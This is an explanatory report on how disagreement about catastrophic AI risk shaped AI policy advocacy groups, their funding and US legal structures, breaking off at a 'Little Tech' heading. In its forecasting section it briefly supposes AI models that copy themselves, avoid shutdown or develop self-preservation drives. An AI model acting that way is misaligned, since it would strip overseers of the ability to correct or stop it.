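# How disagreement over AI risk has shaped the institutions of AI policy advocacy

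## What do the camps disagree about, and what kinds of organisation have they built?

In 2015, organised advocacy about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) amounted to a few small research institutes. By 2026 it included think tanks, trade associations, lobbying groups and committees that spend money on elections. Much of this growth follows from a disagreement over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and whether governments should regulate or slow its development because of that risk. Some organisations exist mainly to reduce the risk, while others mainly try to keep development fast and rules light because their members think delay would do more harm. A third group works on the damage AI does today, such as discrimination and surveillance.

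### Three questions of fact and one of value

A legislature weighing a safety rule for the most advanced AI models faces several questions of fact that nobody can answer yet: how capable AI will become and how soon, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether the rule would make that catastrophe less likely. Its members must also decide how much delay in AI's benefits to accept to avoid a given danger, which research cannot settle.

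A rough sum shows how the pieces fit. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without the rule, r the share of that chance that the rule removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the delay. The rule is worth having when

p × r × L > C

Expectations about AI's capabilities affect p, and they also affect C because delaying more capable AI means delaying larger benefits. The calculation is crude, partly because nobody knows L, but it helps show where the camps disagree.

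The camps differ enormously over p. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the most careful attempt to explain why, a study from April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for near-term events that would change their minds. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20%. The sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12%. If r and L are the same for both groups, these final figures imply that the worried group should tolerate a delay about 170 times as costly as the sceptics should.

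The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90%. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

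The underlying disagreement was about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted demonstrations, such as an evaluator finding that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and to the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One reader replied to the Forecasting Research Institute that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. Both points seem right, which is partly why the dispute is so hard to end.

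The study involved only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, and it predates several generations of AI models. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, paid for it and helped to find the worried participants. AI researchers at large fall in between. In a separate 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the answers of an audience at Harvard, whose median before the event was about 50%, which shows that the estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

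A single number may be the wrong thing to ask for when estimating AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die that certainly has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. If you are asked how confident you should be that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If you are asked whether a star could come up, four in six is reasonable. Two witnesses before a committee could give those two answers about AI because they understood the question differently, even if they agreed on everything else.

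There is less evidence about r, the effect of regulation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements about AI and its risks, but none concerned regulation. The closest was that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and only 17% agreed with it. Supporters of safety rules expect audits and reporting to reveal dangerous abilities before they do harm. Opponents expect regulators to guess wrong and foreign rivals to continue regardless. A person can think p is high and still oppose a particular bill because they think its r is close to zero.

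*Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces most of the disagreement to causal models and forecasts, and little of it to values. That fits the forecasting study, though podcast guests may not state their real reasons. Values still affect L and C. Someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries will set L far higher than someone who counts only those alive now, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases will include in C the patients who die waiting.

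### The camps

A risk-focused group is an organisation whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic or extinction-level risk from advanced AI. Its members think companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control reliably, and that a serious mistake might be impossible to undo. Most also want the benefits of AI. Their demands range from safety testing and disclosure to a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The Future of Life Institute, a risk-focused non-profit, called for that prohibition in September 2025.

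Acceleration-focused groups mainly seek faster AI development and lighter regulation. Their members see AI as a source of medical progress, economic growth and national strength, and they consider every year of delay a loss. They tend to think that existing law already covers most misuse, and that rules for hypothetical dangers protect large companies from small ones that can't afford the lawyers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the best-known backers of this view.

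Present-harms groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, focus mainly on harms already occurring: discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated corporate power. Their members point out that the victims of a biased hiring system or a mistaken arrest exist today, and that identifiable companies and governments are responsible. These groups usually want more regulation, which can put them on the same side of a bill as risk-focused groups, though for quite different reasons.

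Field found two clusters of belief among experts that roughly match the divide between worry and acceleration. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that advanced AI should come sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation and favoured precaution. The least worried respondents also knew least about the theory of AI safety, and Field concludes that the first priority should be to explain the concepts better. That may be optimistic, because people don't usually study a theory they find implausible, and the forecasting study's sceptics barely changed their minds after learning the arguments thoroughly.

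The clusters are also loose, with Field counting correlations as low as 0.25. Only one in ten of the people contacted replied, and about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey shows that many people belong to no camp. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because those figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

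Organisations can be just as hard to place in one camp. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned of a risk of extinction from AI, which their own companies are building. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats.

### From shared meetings to open letters

People who now oppose one another used to attend the same conferences. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then about a year old, gathered researchers, economists and lawyers in San Juan without any press. The programme, given in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), ran from the labour market to whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Elon Musk, one of the speakers, gave the institute $10 million for research grants. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from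 advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), that was about five times the combined annual budgets of the two main institutes in the field. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists the guests at the follow-up conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the extinction argument; Yann LeCun, one of its firmest critics; and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded AI Now that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covered privacy and liberty along with "catastrophic or existential risks". Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) still treated safety researchers and present-harms groups as one community, but questioned whether it would stay cohesive. The argument became public after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023),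 an open letter of 22 March, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It has more than 31,000 signatures. A one-sentence statement on 30 May called for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

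### What each kind of organisation may do

A think tank is an organisation that publishes research and advice on policy, but its treatment under US law depends more on its tax status. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024) sets out the rules for non-profits. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* covers the rules for super PACs, which are committees that exist to spend money on elections.

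| Type | Lobbying | Election campaigns | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity (most think tanks) | Limited | None | No |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | 20% tax on any spending | None | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Yes, but not as the primary activity | Generally no |
| 501(c)(6) trade association | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Yes, but not as the primary activity | Generally no |
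| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates | Yes, though the original source may stay hidden |

The limit on charities is looser than it sounds, because the tax code defines lobbying narrowly, as trying to influence legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to do so. Nonpartisan research generally falls outside the definition, and so does testimony that a legislature officially requests. Talking to a government agency about anything other than legislation doesn't count either, so a think tank can brief regulators on such matters without using up any of its lobbying allowance.

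A public charity may choose a numerical limit on its lobbying. It can spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, then 15%, 10% and finally 5% of further slices, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A charity with a $5 million budget could spend $400,000 on lobbying without paying tax on it. Few charities choose this test. The rest are subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do.

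Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, but generally not gifts to a 501(c)(4), which offers them political freedom and privacy instead. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to send its donors' names to the tax authorities, although it must keep a record of them. An advocacy movement can have both advantages by running a charity for research and a sister 501(c)(4) for lobbying, an arrangement the Supreme Court described with approval in 1983. A trade association represents businesses and may do nothing but lobby for its members' interests.

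Placement fellowships have no tax category of their own. An outside organisation pays an expert to work temporarily in a congressional office or government agency, which gets technical help at little or no cost. House of Representatives ethics guidance allows this if the fellow's duties bring the sponsor no benefit beyond the fellow's education. When the sponsor is a public charity, the names of the donors who fund the fellow can stay private.

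Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings removed the limits on money for independent election spending. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be another organisation. If a wealthy person gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the public report may show only the 501(c)(4)'s name. The commission also let a 501(c)(4), the Club for Growth, sponsor a super PAC and pay its running costs, as the Club's lawyers at Wiley Rein explained in *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010). A super PAC is supposed to stay independent of the candidates it helps, but the commission has weakened that rule by letting candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) objects to this decision.

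### Camps and parties

Polarization here means the sorting of advocates into opposed camps. Some of that sorting is social. In the forecasting study, one of the most informative things either group could learn was whether its own peers had changed their minds. Partisan polarization is the division between political parties, and in AI policy the division between camps has not matched it.

Support for California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, did not divide along party lines. Risk-focused groups supported the bill and acceleration-focused groups fought it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it, but Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, opposed it, and Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump for president that summer, supported it.

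## How did risk-focused groups grow, and who pays for them?

Risk-focused groups get most of their money from donations by a few people who made fortunes in technology. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Many of the field's donors, and many of the people they fund, come from effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money.

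### From university centres to Washington

The early work took place in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Their researchers wrote papers and books and had little to do with legislators. Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, the year of Musk's $10 million gift, and at first mostly funded small research centres and training. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that few people working on AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on AI powerful enough to transform society. Open Philanthropy therefore funded scholarships, careers advice and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford.

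Open Philanthropy then funded institutions that advise policymakers in Washington. It gave CSET, the Georgetown think tank, $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for work on biological threats, to spend at Matheny's discretion. It also gave several smaller grants to the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023).

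A new pressure group has to persuade a congressional office to take a meeting. Lawmakers already went to RAND and Georgetown for advice, so grants to those institutions gave researchers on AI risk easier access to Congress. The drawback was that a lawmaker reading a Georgetown report might not know that a donor with strong views on AI risk had paid for it.

### How a placement fellowship works

Open Philanthropy also helped to put people inside government. Remco Zwetsloot, who studied the AI workforce at CSET, had noticed that applicants with technical skills usually had no experience of policy and were risky to hire. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for a trial fellowship in 2022, which Zwetsloot then turned into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described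 how it works:

1. Horizon selects people with technical expertise, mostly in AI or biotechnology, who would be willing to live on a government salary in the long run.
2. The fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers.
3. Fellows and possible hosts interview each other. A host may be a senator's office, a congressional committee, a federal department or a think tank, and both sides have to agree.
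4. The fellow works full-time for the host for one or two years, while Horizon pays. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates received $70,000.
5. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. Horizon checks in occasionally and helps the fellow to find a permanent job afterwards.

The last step may matter most for long-term influence. The Senate Commerce Committee, for instance, hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Zwetsloot says he would prefer the government to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower it.

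### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Horizon fellows were employed by the three senators who worked most closely on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, although one of the three fellows dealt mainly with biosecurity. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain a licence before building advanced AI. Others were in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

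One charge against Horizon was that it gave its funders hidden influence. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Horizon obscured where its fellows' money came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy staff through a nominally independent foundation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects in which their funder has an interest.

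Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", and that it neither screened applicants for their beliefs about AI nor sent them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placement, even during the trial. Both pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, also pay for congressional fellows. But Politico had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that Horizon chose fellows for their beliefs. But it suggests that people who shared those interests were more likely to apply, and Open Philanthropy would not need to instruct fellows who already agreed with it.

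A clearer example of hidden influence is an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent in April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He attached a detailed licensing proposal, said that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said he asked this because the proposal was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

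Politico's second charge was that the funders had ties to leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing regime, so these ties gave the funders a reason to support licensing.

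Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. He added that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on rich companies and spare small ones. Levine and Raji could both be right, because a licence can cost OpenAI money today and still discourage the next company from catching up. The suggestion that Anthropic wanted licences is weaker, because Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had publicly opposed them that June.

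Raji and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made the third charge. They feared that Congress would spend its limited attention on speculative disasters and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. RAND's spokesman said analysts could and should discuss both. CSET said it chose its own research and that some of its staff emphasised present harms. Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe.

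Politico documented the money and the relationships, but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder or an AI company. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, which never became a bill. At least one of the overlaps soon ended. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, and he left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

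Horizon's independence from its first funder is still in question. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon would have many funders and would refuse donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Yet the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation, $2.66 million.

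The Washington Examiner also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Horizon is hard to describe as partisan. The newspaper complained about limits on selling advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these limits, and one fellow had worked to promote them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A source close to Horizon replied that fellows disagree about such limits, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

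### New advocacy groups, and one that closed

The groups that appeared or expanded after ChatGPT's release were more willing to ask for specific laws. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. Its sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode, a youth group formerly called Encode Justice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing research in September 2023, with indirect funding from Open Philanthropy. In London, ControlAI began lobbying members of parliament and campaigning against superintelligence.

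Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company, told Matsakis that he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, although Open Philanthropy later supported it too. Daniel Colson started the AI Policy Institute, best known for its polls, with gifts from people in technology and finance whom he would not name. Both men had earlier helped organise effective altruism student groups. Matsakis thought the new groups belonged to one ideological tradition, even where they disagreed on details, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it.

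The Center for AI Policy had some of the most ambitious demands, and it ran out of money. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, they told policymakers openly that they were worried about extinction. Their first funding came from the Lightspeed Grants programme and private donors. The group's model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and created a government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate.

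By May 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It needed about $1.6 million a year, mostly for a staff of ten, and had $150,000 left. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, published an appeal listing the funders that had turned the group down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. The appeal did not raise enough, and CAIP announced in its *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

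The group's reputation had fallen quickly. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. A year later, Green-Lowe reported, some funders said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard that the group was a poor use of money. It had made mistakes, such as hiring too quickly and putting people in the wrong jobs.

Readers of the appeal suggested other reasons. One who worked in government relations thought coverage like Politico's had made prominent donors afraid to support federal policy work. If so, the investigation may have hurt a group that had little to do with the network it described. Another reader suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that would slow those companies down, but wasn't confident that this was the reason here.

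### How much money there is, and what it buys

The table gives approximate figures for the main funders. Some money may appear twice, because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Source of the money | AI risk grants, 2025 | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | About $400 million | About $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
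| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | About $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

Coefficient's 2025 figure counts only published grants and includes a fund that covers global catastrophic risks more generally. It exceeds everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI up to October 2023. The $1 billion for 2026 looks doubtful, because it is about what Coefficient gave to all its causes in 2025, including malaria and farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, says that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time building new organisations that could absorb more money later. Longview's estimate assumes that the second half of 2026 will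 match the first, when the running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million.

Much of this money funds technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems themselves safer, rather than policy work. Berger reported that Coefficient's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The increase was almost 70 times the Center for AI Policy's budget. Subtracting the $157 million from the $400 million leaves roughly $240 million for policy research, fellowships, training and everything else, although the two figures may not cover quite the same grants.

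Direct lobbying gets far less money. It appears to receive under 2% of the money in published AI safety grants, and rough guesses that allow for private gifts range from 1% to 15%. The tax rules on lobbying are one reason. Funders also worry that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause or lock in a bad law. But these percentages understate how much money goes into influencing policy, because they exclude spending on think tanks' briefings and Horizon's fellowships.

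Dependence on a few donors has hurt the field before. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become one of effective altruism's main backers, and when FTX collapsed in 2022, organisations that had counted on his grants lost them. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name partly because it wants more donors to share the work. Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of Coefficient's giving across all causes, but much of the money it has raised from such donors in recent years was for global health.

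### Anthropic's shares

The next large source of money is likely to be Anthropic, one of the companies that risk-focused groups want governments to regulate. More than 20 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down when it was new, and its first investors came from effective altruism circles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in 2021. Tallinn was also an early investor, as reported in *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. FTX invested $500 million, and its stake later raised $884 million for the exchange's customers, according to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

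Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard's (2026) *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the same pledge was worth about $38 billion eight months earlier. If 1% of the $112 billion went to AI risk, it would be nearly three times Coefficient's published AI grants for 2025.

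Little of that money has arrived yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they may prefer to support global health or animal welfare. Some grantmakers are preparing anyway. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and opening a larger operation. It explained in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that it is betting on "a lot of philanthropic money" arriving soon.

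Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any return on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. A conflict of interest remains, because a donor who plans to give away every share still has more to give if the price rises. A law that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would reduce its co-founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Someone who believes those donations will save lives has a good motive to doubt that the law is necessary.

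Critics disagree about what such a donor would want. Raji expected the donor to support licences that would protect the leading companies from competition, while some activists expect the donor to oppose any law strong enough to slow those companies down. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants a treaty against building superhuman AI until people know how to control it. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which can be a sensible strategy but also suits Anthropic.

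Elmore's theory fits the Center for AI Policy's closure but not Tallinn's record. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic but favours speed limits and off-switches for AI, and Tallinn's fund supported the Center for AI Policy. Owning shares therefore doesn't determine what a donor will support. But if most of the new donors work at Anthropic, they will probably share many of the company's assumptions, and groups that reject those assumptions will find it harder to raise money.

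The problem is most serious for organisations that check Anthropic's work. Its February 2026 safety policy recommends review by independent bodies and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for such non-profits. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, asked several of these groups about their funding rules. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and has also turned down other gifts. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

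Rules about direct gifts may not be enough. An Anthropic employee could give shares to a pooled fund run by Coefficient or Longview, and the fund could then support an evaluator. The evaluator's budget would still depend on Anthropic's share price, but the employee's name might never appear in the evaluator's accounts.

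## How did acceleration-focused groups grow, and who pays for them?

Anthropic, an AI company, may soon become the largest source of money for risk-focused groups through its shares. Acceleration-focused groups already depend heavily on technology companies, venture capital firms, and libertarian donors such as Charles Koch, whose company refines oil and makes chemicals. Many of these groups are older than the debate over AI risk. Free-market institutes and trade associations had spent years opposing regulation of the internet, and they extended those arguments to AI. A few other groups formed after ChatGPT's release.

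### The older opponents of regulation

Two free-market think tanks, the Cato Institute, which Koch helped to found in the 1970s, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, have long opposed most regulation of technology. Adam Thierer, who worked at Mercatus and then at R Street, a younger think tank with similar views, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without asking the government first, and that the government should step in only once somebody has shown real harm. Most acceleration-focused groups apply this principle to AI. Risk-focused groups think it fails for AI because people might not recover from the first serious accident.

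The institutes supplied the newer groups with staff as well as ideas. Chris Koopman directed the technology policy programme at Mercatus, ran a research centre at Utah State University, and then became chief executive of the Abundance Institute, one of those groups, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, came from the same Utah centre and had earlier worked for Stand Together, Koch's philanthropic network.

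Trade associations such as TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress often accept rules that their member companies can tolerate. In 2025 California considered two bills on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Several industry groups dropped their opposition to one bill, SB 243, after winning concessions, and then backed it as an alternative to the stricter AB 1064 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors, asked Governor Newsom to veto both. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

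### What prompted the newer groups

Alliance for the Future, a 501(c)(4) that launched in Washington in early 2024, is the clearest case of a group formed in response to the opposing camp. In its founding manifesto, the group announced that it had formed to "oppose the escalating panic around AI" and described a "well-funded opposition" with billions of dollars and connections in Washington, London and Brussels. The group's board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible.

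The Abundance Institute was reacting to public fear of technology in general, and risk-focused groups were only one source of that fear. Its 2024 home page blamed "cultural anxieties" and bad policy for holding back energy and other technologies as well as AI. The institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* notes that people first tried ChatGPT a few months after news stories about a supposedly sentient Google chatbot. Koopman said in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* that he had studied the problems of technology policy for years and wanted to start fixing them.

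Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains very young start-ups, launched the American Innovators Network with several smaller companies on 2 April 2025, according to Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). The network's launch statement mentions competition with China but not the debate over AI risk. In it, Luther Lowe of Y Combinator objects to "six or so huge companies" dictating policy. Two months later the network was lobbying against New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for the most advanced models, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network had not formed to fight risk-focused groups, but it was soon opposing a bill they supported.

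### The case for faster development

The case for acceleration starts with the harm done by delay, including to patients who die waiting for a cure. Nobody can identify the people harmed this way, so legislators hear far more often from people harmed by a technology than from those who needed it and didn't get it. Alliance for the Future adds that restrictions are hard to remove, and gives nuclear power as the example. Risk-focused groups have a similar fear of making a mistake that nobody can undo, although a country that regretted its nuclear policy could start building reactors again.

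Acceleration-focused groups also often recall old panics. The University of Utah article mentions warnings that cycling caused appendicitis and that listening to the radio would soften the brain. But a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the warnings that were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

Most of these groups accept that people will misuse AI. They want the law to punish the misuse and leave the model alone. When someone commits fraud with software written in C++, Alliance for the Future argues, the courts punish the fraudster and not everyone who writes C++. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, apply this to liability:

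1. The developer of a general-purpose model can't predict everything that other people will do with it.
2. A developer who might have to pay for all of it will therefore restrict the model too much, or stop it from discussing controversial subjects.
3. Large companies can afford the lawsuits and small ones can't, so the large companies gain.
4. The law should instead hold responsible whoever puts the model to a particular use, such as a company that builds it into a medical device.

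This works well when a person does the harm and a court can find and punish them afterwards, but badly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. It also does little to address the fear that a model might act against everyone's wishes, because there would be no offender to punish. The disagreement over liability is thus partly a disagreement over how likely an AI catastrophe is, since waiting for the first offence is sensible if loss of control is a fantasy.

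Small firms matter to the argument because the cost of obeying a rule doesn't shrink with the company. Suppose an audit and the lawyers cost $500,000 a year. That is a tenth of revenue for a start-up that takes in $5 million, but a negligible share of Google's. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some of the companies the firm invests in may not have a general counsel, let alone a policy team. Rules that differ between states raise the cost further. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills before state legislatures by the end of February 2025. Most bills never become law, so that number exaggerates the burden, but a start-up that sells across the country has to follow all the ones that do.

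Legislators can exempt small firms, but an exemption may not help a firm that builds on somebody else's large model. Many start-ups use open-source models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Alliance for the Future estimated that training Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware. Once Meta had paid for that, other people could adapt the model and inspect it for security faults. Developers can't monitor how people use a model or recall it after publishing it this way, so liability for misuse might end open publication. Risk-focused groups draw the opposite conclusion, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

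Competition with China gives these groups another reason to doubt that American rules would reduce the risk. It also raises C, because with delay the United States would lose economic and military power as well as time. Chilson and Smith warn that China "is poised to take the lead" if American developers stumble. The China argument is in tension with the argument for open source, because Chinese companies can download American models too. One possible answer is that the United States gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its technology, and Chilson and Smith want regulators to count that benefit. That may be right, but only if the influence is worth more than the help to a rival.

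### "Little Tech"

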